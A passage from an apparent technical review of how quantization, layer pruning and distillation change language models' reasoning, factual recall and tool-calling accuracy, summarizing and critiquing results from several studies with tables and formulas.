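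The correlation has clear exceptions, and a model can get much worse at reasoning without writing much longer answers. The 8-billion-weight Llama student lost 14.5 points with 3-bit AWQ, while its answers grew only from 9,600 to 10,100 tokens. With 3-bit GPTQ it lost 11.6 points, less than with AWQ, but its answers grew to 12,700 tokens. The 14-billion-weight Qwen lost 5.2 points with GPTQ, and its answers became slightly shorter.

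To find out whether the extra text causes errors, the Meta researchers sorted the smallest Qwen model's wrong answers on MATH-500 by type. GPT-5 did most of the sorting, after the researchers had adjusted its instructions until it agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. They counted an error as overthinking if the model reached the right answer but did not give it as its final answer. The remaining errors were wrong plans, wrong calculations, and faults such as bad formatting. The totals below are calculated from the accuracies on the 500 problems.

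| Version | All errors | Overthinking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 72 | 19 | 26% |
| GPTQ, 3-bit weights | 142 | 39 | 27% |
| FlatQuant, 4-bit throughout | 168 | 64 | 38% |
| AWQ, 3-bit weights | 265 | 139 | 52% |

Overthinking accounts for 120 of the 193 errors that AWQ added. But other errors also more than doubled, from 53 to 126, and under GPTQ overthinking's share of errors hardly changed. A model that tries many answers in a very long output is more likely to include the right one by accident, so the AWQ overthinking count may include problems that the model never really solved.

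The proposed explanation is that rounding matters most where the model is uncertain. When the researchers ran the original and 3-bit models on identical text, the two models' probabilities differed most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and least at mathematical and formatting tokens. Such words are also two to four times as likely to be among the model's top 20 candidates when it is uncertain as when it is certain. A small change in the probabilities at uncertain points can make the model start a new line of reasoning when it was about to finish.

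Their remedy is to make such words less likely. They listed 50 words and word pieces that express hesitation and changed the score z of each one before the model turned its scores into probabilities:

z′ = z − λ.

The penalty divides the odds of writing the word by e^λ. With λ = 1, a probability of 0.40 for "Wait" drops to about 0.20, while a probability of 0.99 drops only to 0.97. The penalty therefore mostly changes close decisions. It needs no training and adds no computation.

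Penalizing hesitation words shortened the smallest Qwen's output by 12% to 23%, averaged over its quantized versions and the five tests, and left accuracy the same or slightly higher. Penalizing 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Making the hesitation words more likely increased length by up to 445% and lowered accuracy by up to 34%, which is good evidence that excess hesitation can cause errors. With 3-bit AWQ, the penalty cut overthinking errors on MATH-500 from 139 to 58 and raised accuracy from 47.0% to 61.2%, still well below the unquantized model's 85.6%.

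The penalty also improves intact models, so it looks less like a fix for quantization. With the best λ for each version, the intact 14-billion-weight Qwen gained 3.4 points and its 3-bit AWQ version gained 0.6, widening the gap between them from 4.0 to 6.7 points. Only three of the 14 heavily quantized versions in the study's main results gained more than their intact models. Choosing the best λ after seeing the scores also inflates all of these gains. Most of the accuracy lost to quantization evidently comes from something other than hesitation.

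### Removing layers

Pruning whole layers produces the sharpest contrast in how knowledge and reasoning degrade. Gromov and colleagues could remove 40% to 50% of Llama 2 70B's layers before its MMLU score collapsed to chance, but its GSM8K and HellaSwag scores began to fall as soon as they removed any layers.

They thought deep layers might matter for reasoning but not for storing knowledge, or might matter whenever a model has to write many tokens before answering. To tell these explanations apart, they had the model write a chain of thought before answering MMLU questions. The score again stayed nearly flat over a wide range of pruning levels, which they took as initial evidence for the first explanation.

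The test shows that a pruned model can write a good deal of text and still answer correctly, but it is weaker evidence that the reasoning in that text survived. Writing a chain of thought lowered the intact model's MMLU score from about 69% to about 43%, so the working evidently wasn't helping. A model that already knows the answer can also get a question right despite nonsense in the working. That is less likely on GSM8K, where each number depends on the one before.

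HellaSwag is a doubtful test of reasoning, though it seems to address the objection about written answers, since the model writes nothing. Von Rad and colleagues classed it as a test of knowledge, and picking a plausible ending is close to ordinary text prediction. Gromov and colleagues also found that prediction of web text worsened steadily as they removed layers.

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Removing a single layer could sharply lower scores on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a coding test, but news summarization scores mostly remained stable. Summarization also requires generating text, so text generation alone can't explain the drop.

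Repetitive text didn't explain the drops in score either. At the layers where Qwen's and Llama's maths and coding scores dropped most, the text was still largely fluent. Removing one late layer from Mistral made it ramble after a valid answer, with no corresponding drop in score.

In one example, a man has 32 chickens that each lay 6 eggs a day, and the question is how many eggs he collects in a week. The pruned model set up the calculation correctly but wrote that 32 × 6 is 364 and that 364 × 7 is 2,448. Both products are wrong, and the right total is 1,344. In code, a pruned model opened a square bracket and closed it with a round one, which stops the whole program from running.

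### Written answers and chosen answers

Wang and Bagci found that a task is more fragile when the model has to write even a short answer than when it chooses one, so comparisons between multiple-choice knowledge tests and written reasoning tests are suspect. Shrestha and colleagues found a large gap between the two formats after they removed a quarter of Llama's layers and fine-tuned the rest. On average, the model retained 90% of its score on seven multiple-choice tests and 63% on four tests with written answers. The next table corrects the multiple-choice scores for guessing.

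| Test | Raw retention | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 98% | 97% |
| WinoGrande | 103% | 110% |
| ARC, easy | 92% | 89% |
| ARC, hard | 88% | 76% |
| PIQA | 91% | 75% |
| HellaSwag | 83% | 70% |
| OpenBookQA | 77% | 11% |
| GSM8K | 76% | 76% |
| Summarization | 75% | 75% |
| HumanEval+ | 63% | 63% |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 39% | 39% |

The corrected average for multiple choice is 76%, which reduces the gap to 12 points. Most of that reduction comes from OpenBookQA, where the intact model scored only about 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. Without that test, the correction reduces the gap only from 29 points to 23. Even so, GSM8K now ranks among the multiple-choice tests, above HellaSwag and well below MMLU, and the coding tests pull the written average down.

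Qwen's results support the same conclusion. Pruned and repaired by the same procedure, Qwen retained 33% of its GSM8K score and about 55% of its MMLU score. If the intact MMLU score is s, retention corrected for the 25% expected from guessing is (0.55s − 0.25)/(s − 0.25), which cannot exceed 40% even for a perfect intact score. The correction therefore reduces the gap from 22 points to at most 7. In Mistral, summarization degraded more than reasoning. After researchers removed a quarter of the model's layers, summarization retained at most 11% of its score under any repair they tried, while GSM8K retained up to 42%.

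The claim that layer removal spares knowledge and destroys reasoning doesn't hold up well after accounting for guessing and answer format, but some narrower results do. Shrestha and colleagues asked models 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?" and checked only which of the ten digits they ranked first. Removing a quarter of the layers lowered the average accuracy of three models to 29%, compared with about 10% for guessing, and fine-tuning recovered only part of the loss. Because the test required no chain of thought or answer template, the drop shows that arithmetic itself got worse. It doesn't show that arithmetic is more fragile than knowledge of equal difficulty, because even the intact Llama answered only 60% of these questions correctly.

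Comparisons within one format also remain valid despite the objection. In Wang and Bagci's experiments, addition became more fragile with each extra number, and in the quantization tests above, AIME lost far more than GSM8K although both require written working. Both results support the view that problems with more or harder steps fail earlier. They do not support a fixed rank for "reasoning" as a whole, and when Wang and Bagci tested long answers, GSM8K's rank differed between kinds of damage.

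### Calibration text and further training

Better calibration text can prevent part of the loss in reasoning. Von Rad and colleagues found that including reasoning problems in this text helped their pruned models. Liu and colleagues tested the effect on quantization in the smallest Qwen student by replacing Wikipedia passages with the intact model's own solutions to maths problems. With 3-bit GPTQ, this raised the average score from 28.3 to 38.1, recovering 48% of the loss from the intact model's 48.7. The MATH-500 score alone rose from 49.4% to 71.6%.

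AWQ, which relies less on the calibration sample, gained only 1.8 points from the same change. Much of the apparent fragility of reasoning under GPTQ may therefore come from poorly chosen calibration text. The gain was largest in mathematics, as expected from calibrating on maths solutions, and the score on GPQA-Diamond fell slightly.

After layer removal, a model needs further training, and how well it recovers depends heavily on the source of the training answers. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned pruned models on either the answers in public instruction data or the intact model's own answers to the same prompts. For Llama, the intact model's answers raised average retention on written tests from 32% to 63%. The fine-tuning ran on a single 80 GB graphics card.

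They then tried to restore performance on GSM8K directly. They had the intact models generate eight solutions to each problem in the GSM8K training set, then retrained all the weights of the pruned models on those solutions.

| Model | Pruned | After training on GSM8K | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.1% | 65.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9% | 51.5% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 11.3% | 46.1% |

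Shrestha and colleagues present this as a favourable setting in which recovery is still incomplete, but two of the models did better elsewhere in the same study, so it can't be the limit of what training can restore. Llama retained 76% of its GSM8K score after the cheaper fine-tuning on general instructions, compared with 65% here. Mistral reached 28.5% when the researchers followed general fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, though it had lost seven layers in that experiment instead of eight. Its score fell sharply when the reinforcement learning went on too long. The same combination of training raised Qwen's retention only from 33% to 42%.

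Far more training doesn't guarantee recovery either. Minitron-Depth was distilled on about 94 billion tokens, but after Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned it, it retained only 49% on GSM8K and 34% on MBPP+. It also still did poorly on the one-digit arithmetic questions. Its developers reported better results after further training on maths, code and instructions, but the public model hasn't had that training. Someone who mainly wants a faster model can lose much less performance by removing only two layers, which left Llama and Qwen with 85% to 90% of their performance and made them 10% to 15% faster.

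## What distilled models keep and lose

When a quantized model fails a question that the original answered, rounding caused the failure, because nothing else changed. A distilled student's failure is harder to explain, because its weights are new or heavily retrained. Its training text may never have taught the ability, which better text would fix. The student may instead have too few weights to learn the ability, and then better text would not help. If researchers made the student by pruning a larger model, the pruning may also have removed the ability before distillation began.

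Two comparisons of distilled models seem to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that R1's students lose memorized knowledge more than reasoning. Von Rad and colleagues find that the Minitron students, which NVIDIA pruned from Llama 3.1 8B, keep nearly all of their knowledge score but lose much of their mathematical ability. R1's students learned from written reasoning, while the Minitron students apparently learned from general text, which could explain the different results.

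### R1, its quantized versions and its students

Zhang and colleagues used four tests. AIME 2024 has 30 competition problems with whole-number answers. FOLIO has 203 questions on whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain given some premises. Temporal Sequences has 250 four-option questions about when a person was free, given a timeline of their day. The fourth test, MuSiQue, was limited to 100 questions that require combining several facts, such as who wrote a certain book and where that person was born. The models had to recall these facts without supporting text. The F1 score for MuSiQue gives partial credit to answers that share words with the correct one.

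| Model | AIME | FOLIO | Temporal | MuSiQue, exact | MuSiQue, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 671B | 73.3 | 76.4 | 99.6 | 17.0 | 27.5 |
| R1 at 2.51 bits | 76.7 | 77.8 | 100.0 | 17.0 | 24.4 |
| R1 at 1.58 bits | 66.7 | 75.4 | 94.0 | 14.0 | 22.3 |
| Llama student, 70B | 65.6 | 79.8 | 99.9 | 13.3 | 21.6 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 64.4 | 82.3 | 99.9 | 2.7 | 11.0 |
| Llama student, 8B | 42.2 | 71.9 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
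| Qwen student, 7B | 46.7 | 78.0 | 75.6 | 0.0 | 3.6 |

The 2.51-bit version performs very similarly to R1. Its higher AIME score comes from solving one extra problem in a single run. It rounds about 88% of the weights aggressively but stores the more sensitive parts at 4 to 32 bits.

At 1.58 bits, R1 would take up about 133 GB, close to the 140 GB of the 70-billion-weight student at 16 bits. The two score almost the same on AIME and MuSiQue, so neither quantization nor distillation has a clear advantage in recall for this amount of memory.

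Zhang and colleagues base their claim about knowledge partly on the two larger students. The Qwen student has fewer than half as many weights as the Llama student and matches it on reasoning, but its F1 score on MuSiQue is only half as high. However, the number of weights evidently isn't the only thing that determines recall. Llama and Qwen come from different developers and were trained on different text. R1 has nearly ten times as many weights as the Llama student, but the student's F1 is only 22% lower. A 4-billion-weight student of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, built on Qwen3, got 4 exact matches and an F1 of 6.7, more than either small student of R1.

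### Facts and mathematics by model size

Comparing students within one family gives better evidence. The next table shows the smaller student's score as a share of the larger one's, with FOLIO and Temporal Sequences scores corrected for guessing.

| Test | Llama, 8B compared with 70B | Qwen, 7B compared with 32B |
|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 83% | 91% |
| Temporal Sequences | 75% | 68% |
| AIME | 64% | 73% |
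| MuSiQue, F1 | 21% | 33% |

In both families, recall falls much more steeply than competition mathematics as the models get smaller. The Qwen comparison is less clean because the 7-billion-weight student started from a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics, which probably helped it on AIME.

MuSiQue scores also fall faster than recall of individual facts. Suppose that every question needs two facts, and that a large model recalls half of them and a small one a quarter. The large model would answer 25% of the questions and the small one about 6%, so halving recall would cut the score by three quarters. By this reasoning, the smaller Llama's ratio of 21% on MuSiQue would mean that it recalls about 45% as many facts as the larger one. The figure for the smaller Qwen would be about 57%. The gap with AIME would shrink from 40 points or more to between 15 and 20. This is only a rough guide,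 because F1 gives partial credit and AIME problems also take several steps.

To separate recall from reasoning, Zhang and colleagues gave the two small students the ten passages most similar to each question. F1 rose from 4.4 to 14.5 for Llama and from 3.6 to 13.5 for Qwen. With the passages, the small Qwen student scored higher than the 32-billion-weight student did without them. The group considers this strong evidence that shrinking the model reduced its knowledge and not its reasoning. But exact matches rose only from 0 to 2 in 100, below the larger student's 2.7. Either the search missed some of the necessary passages or the small students could not combine them. Testing the larger student with the same passages would help distinguish these explanations.

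These scores also don't show that distillation removed any facts. The 8-billion-weight student might recall as much as the original Llama model did. Testing that would require MuSiQue scores for the original Llama and Qwen models.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that pruning harms recall more than quantization does, as expected if knowledge depends on the number of weights, but their results for the 70-billion-weight student are mixed. With 3-bit GPTQ, the student kept 71% of its AIME score and 55% of its F1. With SparseGPT at 50% sparsity, it kept 36% of its AIME score and 63% of its F1. At 40% sparsity, F1 fell more than AIME did, from 21.8 to 13.8 compared with 63.3 to 56.7. The size of the student affects recall more than mathematics in these families, but the same pattern doesn't hold for every way of removing or rounding weights.

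### Tracing abilities to weights

Zhang and colleagues also tried to find the weights that matter most for reasoning. They used GPT-4o to mark passages in 120 outputs where a model went back on an earlier step, expressed uncertainty, tested an example or brought in a fact. For each kind of passage, they averaged each weight matrix's output over the marked passages and subtracted its average over the whole texts. The difference, u, is the direction in which the matrix's output typically moves when the model behaves that way.

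They then estimated how much a small push in that direction would change the model's prediction loss L on the outputs:

importance = (1/N) · | Σ u · ∂L/∂a |,

where a is the output of the matrix and the sum runs over the N outputs that contain the behaviour. The gradient gives an approximate answer for every matrix at once, so the researchers didn't have to alter each one and run the model again.

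In the 8-billion-weight Llama student, the most important matrix for all four behaviours was the up projection in the last layer, one of the matrices that process each token separately. To check this, the researchers rounded only that matrix, which holds 0.7% of the weights, to 3 bits. The average score on the three reasoning tests fell from 65.2% to 48.9%.

Rounding the up projection in the first layer did almost as much damage as rounding the last-layer matrix, lowering the average to 50.5%, although its importance score was the lowest of the 32 up projections. It lowered the AIME score more, to 6.7% compared with 20.0%. In three follow-up tests on AIME, however, the last-layer matrix was more sensitive. The method therefore seems to have found an important matrix, but its ranking of the others is less reliable.

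This tracing can't explain why students recall facts so much worse than they reason, because the same matrix ranked first for bringing in facts and for the other behaviours. It does show that distillation changed which weights matter. In the original Llama 3.1 8B, the last-layer up projection wasn't among the top three matrices in its layer for expressing uncertainty. This change doesn't justify Zhang and colleagues' inference that the original values of the weights contribute little to the student's reasoning, because the student started from those values and may still depend on them, even if a different matrix now has the largest effect.

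### The Minitron students

R1's 8-billion-weight Llama student and the Minitron students started from the same model, but they differ in more than their training text.

| | R1's student | Minitron students |
|---|---|---|
| Weights removed | None | About half |
| What they learned from | R1's written reasoning | A Llama teacher's probabilities |
| Main test of knowledge | Recalling several facts and writing the answer | Choosing one of four options on MMLU |
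| Main test of mathematics | AIME | GSM8K and MATH-500 |

Part of the contradiction comes from the tests' answer formats. For R1's students, the hardest recall test required several facts and a written answer, while two of the three reasoning tests were multiple choice. For Minitron, the knowledge tests were multiple choice and the mathematics tests required written working. In each study, the ability tested in the easier format seemed to be better preserved.

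Answer format can't explain all of Minitron's losses in mathematics, though. The depth version, which lost half of Llama's layers, scored 60.87% on MMLU, close to the intact model's 61.38%, but its GSM8K score fell from 76.80% to 29.95%. The next table gives the retention of three students that von Rad and colleagues tested, with MMLU corrected for guessing.

| Student | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
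|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-Depth | 99% | 39% | 19% |
| Minitron-Width | 91% | 67% | 41% |
| Low-Rank Clone, from Qwen 2.5 7B | 85% | 74% | 21% |

The depth version of the Minitron student is much worse at mathematics than the other version because of how it was pruned, since the two have the same number of weights and were distilled by the same procedure on the same text. Sreenivas and colleagues chose to delete the block of layers whose removal least reduced accuracy on WinoGrande, a two-option test. That choice may have favoured the kind of ability that multiple-choice tests measure.

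The drop from 76.80% probably also overstates what Minitron lost. Von Rad and colleagues generally used instruction-tuned models, which have had further training on requests and good answers. The public Minitron models haven't had this training. Shrestha and colleagues found that Minitron-Depth kept 49.2% of the intact model's score on GSM8K. Minitron-Depth scored 23.9%, which implies an intact score of about 48.6%, presumably that of Llama before instruction tuning.

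Against a baseline of 48.6%, the scores von Rad and colleagues measured would mean that the depth version retained 62% and the width version 106%. These figures are rough because the two groups prompted the models differently. Even so, the width version may have lost little of the mathematical ability Llama had before instruction tuning, and much of its apparent loss may be skill it was never trained to have.

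### Changing the training text at a fixed size

Other small models' scores also suggest that Minitron's weakness in mathematics isn't due to its size. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* compares an earlier Minitron model, which has 4 billion weights, with other small models on GSM8K. Minitron scored 24.1%, close to the 23.9% of Google's similarly sized Gemma 2 model. Yet Qwen2 scored 58.5% with 1.3 billion weights outside its vocabulary tables, half as many as Minitron's 2.6 billion. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 55%. A small model can evidently learn to solve these problems, although some developers may have used training text that closely resembles the test.

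The larger Minitron in the same work has 8 billion weights and scored 51.3%, while the 15-billion-weight model NVIDIA derived it from scored 48.5%. Pruning about half of a model's weights before distillation therefore doesn't always reduce its mathematical ability.

NVIDIA later distilled the same pruned reasoning model on different mixes of reasoning examples and general pretraining text, using about 6 billion tokens (*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2*, 2025). Mathematics accuracy was highest when 70% of the data came from post-training, the stage that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions. This result and the partial recovery on GSM8K that Shrestha and colleagues got from task-specific training both support the view that training text matters.

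Two evaluations of Low-Rank Clone offer a less direct comparison. Von Rad and colleagues measured 64.3% on GSM8K for the 4-billion-weight student of Qwen 2.5 7B. *Reasoning-preserved Efficient Distillation of Large Language Models via Activation-aware Initialization* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports 34% for a version without instruction tuning. Both evaluations found MMLU scores of about 65%. If von Rad and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version, as they generally did, extra training again greatly improved mathematics without changing the knowledge score. Differences in the prompts might account for some of the gap.

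### Different results from the same text

Training text is only part of the explanation. RED, a method from He and colleagues, produced students that were much better at mathematics than Low-Rank Clone's, with the same teachers, student sizes and training text. Both methods freeze the teacher's weights and train small matrices that compress its running vector into fewer numbers. Low-Rank Clone starts these matrices at small random values. RED instead makes each matrix select the positions in the vector that have the largest average values on a small text sample.

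| Student | MMLU, Low-Rank Clone | MMLU, RED | GSM8K, Low-Rank Clone | GSM8K, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, from Llama 3.2 3B | 50 | 51 | 21 | 44 |
| 1.7B, from Qwen 2.5 3B | 55 | 55 | 9 | 42 |
| 2.7B, from Llama 2 7B | 32 | 32 | 9 | 15 |
| 4B, from Qwen 2.5 7B | 65 | 62 | 34 | 49 |

He and colleagues attribute the poor mathematics of the older method to a loss of variety in the model's internal vectors. They measure this variety by the effective rank,

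effective rank = exp( −Σ p_j · log p_j ),

where p_j is the share of the variation that lies along the j-th independent direction. If the vectors vary equally along four directions, the effective rank is 4. If 97% of the variation lies along one direction and 1% along each of the others, it is about 1.2, and the vectors for different tokens become hard to tell apart. In a simplified model of the training, random starting values lead to this result because a direction that is already strong grows faster than a weak one. RED starts all the selected directions at equal strength.

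One of their examples shows how this could spoil a calculation. A tree is 5 feet tall and grows 4 inches a month, and the question is how tall it will be in two years. Low-Rank Clone correctly worked out the current height, 60 inches, and the growth, 96 inches. It then multiplied 96 by 12 instead of adding 60, and got the multiplication wrong as well. In Low-Rank Clone, the vectors for different steps of the solution were much more alike than in RED.

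However, RED also changes the distillation temperature τ, which controls how sharply the teacher's probabilities distinguish between tokens:

p(v) = exp(z_v/τ) / Σ_u exp(z_u/τ),

where z_v is the teacher's score for token v. Suppose that only two tokens are plausible and their scores differ by 4. At a temperature of 1, the teacher gives the better one a probability of 98%. At 40, the value that Low-Rank Clone uses, it gives it only about 52%. He and colleagues tested both temperatures with both kinds of starting values on the 1.5-billion-weight student.

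| Starting values | Temperature | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 25 | 5 |
| Random | 40 | 50 | 4 |
| Selected positions | 1 | 50 | 44 |
| Selected positions | 40 | 52 | 8 |

At a temperature of 40, better starting values raised the GSM8K score only from 4% to 8%. Lowering the temperature as well raised the score to 44%, but a student with random starting values failed to learn at the lower temperature, so the large gain needed both changes. A loss of variety at the start of training can't explain why the student with selected positions still scored only 8% at the high temperature. One plausible reason for that low score is that blurred probabilities harm written solutions more than multiple-choice answers.

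The older method scores 4% in this table and 21% in the previous one, apparently because He and colleagues retrained it for this table and used the developers' public version for the previous one. The exact size of RED's advantage is therefore uncertain. But all four rows use the same teacher, training text and student size, and MMLU is almost the same in three of them while GSM8K ranges from 4% to 44%. A low mathematics score is therefore weak evidence that a student is too small or that its training text lacked mathematics.

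### What the teacher's weights and the student's size contribute

A pruned student can get much of its knowledge directly from the teacher's weights. *Small LLMs* (2026) compares a 4-billion-parameter model pruned from Llama 3.1 8B with one of the same size trained from scratch. After 10 billion tokens of training, the pruned model averaged about 66% on eight multiple-choice tests, and the one trained from scratch averaged 47%. On the hard ARC science questions, the pruned model scored 42.2%, while the other scored 25.3%, about what guessing would score. Even after 30 billion tokens, the model trained from scratch averaged only 55.5%. This helps explain how the Minitron students kept so much of their MMLU score with relatively little training.

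A student's size probably also limits how much reasoning it can learn from good examples. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a test in which a student receives the first part of a verified solution and has to recover the rest of the reasoning. With the same teacher, higher-capacity students could make use of more of its solutions. The paper proposes rewriting solutions that a student can't follow, or breaking them into smaller steps, before training.

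## Tool use and long tasks

A language model becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The model outputs an action, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input before the model generates the next action. Most actions are calls to tools, which are functions that might look up an order or run a command. To cancel an order, the model might have to write `{"name": "cancel_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "1182"}}`.

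A model that uses tools has to write each call correctly as well as decide what to do. In customer service, for example, a call to cancel an order fails if a bracket is missing, if no such tool exists or if the order number is wrong. The model also has to follow its instructions, which may allow a cancellation only after the customer confirms it. It has to notice when a call fails and try something else, and it may have to do all this for dozens of steps. Compression could damage any of these abilities without lowering scores on single-question tests.

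### Single calls

Wang and Bagci tested the simplest case, a single tool call written as JSON. They gave each of four models 200 requests and damaged the models with random noise or Wanda pruning. Format failures made up 68.4% of the errors the damage caused, and 77.4% of these malformed calls still had the right function and arguments.

| Error caused by damage | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Broken format, right function and arguments | 53% |
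| Broken format, wrong function or arguments | 15% |
| Valid format, wrong function or arguments | 32% |

A perfect repair of the format would fix about half of the errors. The task was 2.3 times as fragile under strict scoring, which requires a valid format, as under scoring of the content alone. By the researchers' formula, a damaged model that keeps 90% of its content score would keep 0.9^2.3, or 78%, of its strict score. One that keeps 70% for content would keep 44%. As with short answers, much of what looks like lost ability is a failure to write the answer in the required format.

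A program can prevent format failures through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the template. This guarantees a readable call, but a badly damaged model might still fill it with the wrong content. Wang and Bagci didn't test constrained decoding, so the 53% is an estimate of what it could repair. They also didn't test function calls on quantized models.

Evidence on instruction following is less consistent. Wanda pruning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's instruction-following score by about a quarter in tests by von Rad and colleagues, while Wang and Bagci, using a different benchmark, found this ability among the most robust. Before pruning, Llama satisfied only 28% of the prompts in von Rad and colleagues' tests, which makes it a poor baseline for measuring losses from compression.

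### Plans and simulated environments

In *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether compression does more damage when a model has to plan and act. They compared 15 models, including small models, ordinary models with up to 32 billion weights and models distilled from R1. Their compression methods included GPTQ, AWQ, Wanda and SparseGPT, all at default settings.

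The tool-use tests came from T-Eval, which has 553 requests that take an average of 5.8 tool calls each. It gives separate scores for skills such as planning, choosing a tool and reviewing the result. For workflow planning, the models had to break a task into a graph of steps. The tests of "real-world applications" put the models in 270 simulated environments, including science experiments, text adventures, planning puzzles and tasks with working tools.

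With 4-bit weights, scores fell by 1% to 3% in tool use and workflow planning, but by 10% to 15% in the simulated environments. This may be because small losses compound when each action depends on the previous one. If a model kept 98% of its success rate on every call, it would keep 0.98^5.8, or 89%, over a request with 5.8 calls. That would be enough to explain the difference, but the environments also differ from the other tests in subject and difficulty. Some samples are also small, with only 20 text adventures.

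The average for 4-bit weights also combines methods with different results. Dong and colleagues report that only AWQ and Wanda kept acceptable performance in the simulated environments, which implies that GPTQ, a 4-bit method like AWQ, did not. Model size also mattered. On two demanding sets of planning tasks, the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 lost up to 50% of its performance under GPTQ and AWQ, while the 32-billion-weight version lost nothing and sometimes improved slightly.

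When memory could hold only 1.5 to 3 billion weights at 16 bits, a small 16-bit model generally beat a larger quantized one. When it could hold about 7 billion, a 32-billion-weight model at 4 bits began to do better. Tool use also degraded more when the models had to answer in JSON than when they could write plain text, which fits the results for single calls.

The worst scores came from distilled models. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model distilled from R1 scored 43.6% on tool use, compared with 70% for the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B, and 20% on workflow planning, compared with 44%. On the planning puzzles, the distilled model made 1% of the possible progress, compared with 33% for the ordinary model. Dong and colleagues suggest that R1 had too little training in tool use to pass the skill on, and that a small student loses tool-use ability as it learns reasoning.

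The student started from a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics, which may already have been poor with tools, so this comparison can't show that distillation removed the ability. Limited capacity can't fully explain the result either, because the student with 1.5 billion weights did better on workflow planning than those with 7 and 8 billion.

### More errors at the same score

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked at individual tool calls as well as final scores on τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer. Only the agent has tools in the retail tasks, but in the telecom tasks the customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode, and the agent has to ask the customer to use them.

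Six open-weight models attempted 114 tasks per domain, four times each, at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The 4-bit versions used AWQ, which rounded only the weights. The simulated customer was always the same 16-bit model. An agent succeeded if the database ended up in the right state. The benchmark ended the conversation after ten failed tool calls.

The table shows the final scores and the share of the agent's calls that had the main type of error in each domain. In retail, that error was referring to a record that couldn't be found, and in telecom it was calling a tool the agent didn't have. "MoE" marks mixture-of-experts models.

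| Domain and model | Score, 16-bit | Score, 4-bit | Errors, 16-bit | Errors, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Gemma 4 31B | 47.5 | 52.1 | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Retail, Gemma 4 26B MoE | 51.8 | 47.6 | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Retail, Qwen 3.6 27B | 53.3 | 54.2 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Retail, Qwen 3.6 35B MoE | 59.9 | 60.4 | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Telecom, Gemma 4 31B | 66.7 | 65.4 | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Telecom, Gemma 4 26B MoE | 54.2 | 50.7 | 19.3% | 23.1% |
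| Telecom, Qwen 3.6 27B | 96.3 | 96.9 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Telecom, Qwen 3.6 35B MoE | 98.2 | 96.3 | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Telecom, Qwen 3.5 27B | 98.2 | 96.3 | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Telecom, Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.6 | 95.2 | 0.6% | 0.4% |

None of the ten changes in score is statistically significant. In seven cases, Jang and colleagues could rule out a change of more than 7.5 points. For a model that scores 66.7, though, 7.5 points is 11% of the score, so these results don't entirely rule out losses as large as those Dong and colleagues found. At 8 bits, neither the scores nor the error rates got significantly worse.

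After 4-bit quantization, Gemma 4 31B's calls to tools it didn't have rose from 649 to 1,646 on telecom tasks. Of the 24 tool names it used wrongly, 23 belonged to real tools on the customer's side, so it was trying to do things that only the customer could do. The intact model made the same mistakes less often, and only three of the quantized model's 1,646 bad calls used a name that the intact model had never tried.

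The final score hardly changed because the benchmark allows so many errors. Jang and colleagues recalculated the scores, counting a conversation as a failure if it had more than a set number of failed calls. With a limit of five, the gap between the two versions grew from 1.3 to 7.5 points. With a limit of two, the intact model would score about 57% and the 4-bit model about 40%. Real tasks can be that strict, for example when an action can't be undone. However, the team reused old conversations and didn't rerun the benchmark with a lower limit.

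This strong effect appeared in only one of the ten comparisons. The error rate rose significantly in one other, Qwen 3.5 27B in telecom, but only to 1.2%. Jang and colleagues argue that quantization multiplies errors the intact model already makes, so a developer could judge the risk from the intact model's error rate. The two Gemma models cast doubt on this advice, since they started with almost the same error rate in telecom and only one got much worse. In that model, the error rate also rose by about 18 points per task regardless of how many errors the intact model had made on that task.

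Their explanation is that rounding overturns close decisions, much as it flips narrow answers on ordinary tests. If the right choice leads its strongest rival by a margin m, and rounding adds random noise η, they give the change in the chance of an error as

Δp = E[σ(−(m + η)/τ)] − σ(−m/τ),

where σ is the logistic function, τ sets how sharply the margin decides the choice, and E is the average over the noise. They say that this change is greatest near m = 0. But if the noise is symmetric, both terms are exactly one half at m = 0, and the change is zero. Noise corrects narrowly wrong choices just as it spoils narrowly right ones. Errors therefore increase only if the model has more narrowly right choices than narrowly wrong ones. This is plausible for a model that gets four out of five calls right, but nobody can check it from the logs, which contain no probabilities.

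### Retries and reminders

The ten-error limit already gives the agent many chances to retry, and in telecom these retries recovered nearly all of the damaged 4-bit Gemma's score. However, the model made 29% more calls per conversation than the original and used up its ten errors in 46 of 456 conversations, compared with 5 for the original.

Jang and colleagues also tested a more targeted repair on five models in telecom. After a failed call, they gave the agent a list of the available tools and prompted it to work out what had gone wrong and try again, up to three times. The table shows the results for Gemma 4 31B.

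| | 16-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit with repair | 4-bit with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to tools the agent didn't have | 19.5% | 38.3% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| Failed calls per conversation | 1.45 | 3.64 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Conversations that used up the error limit | 5 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
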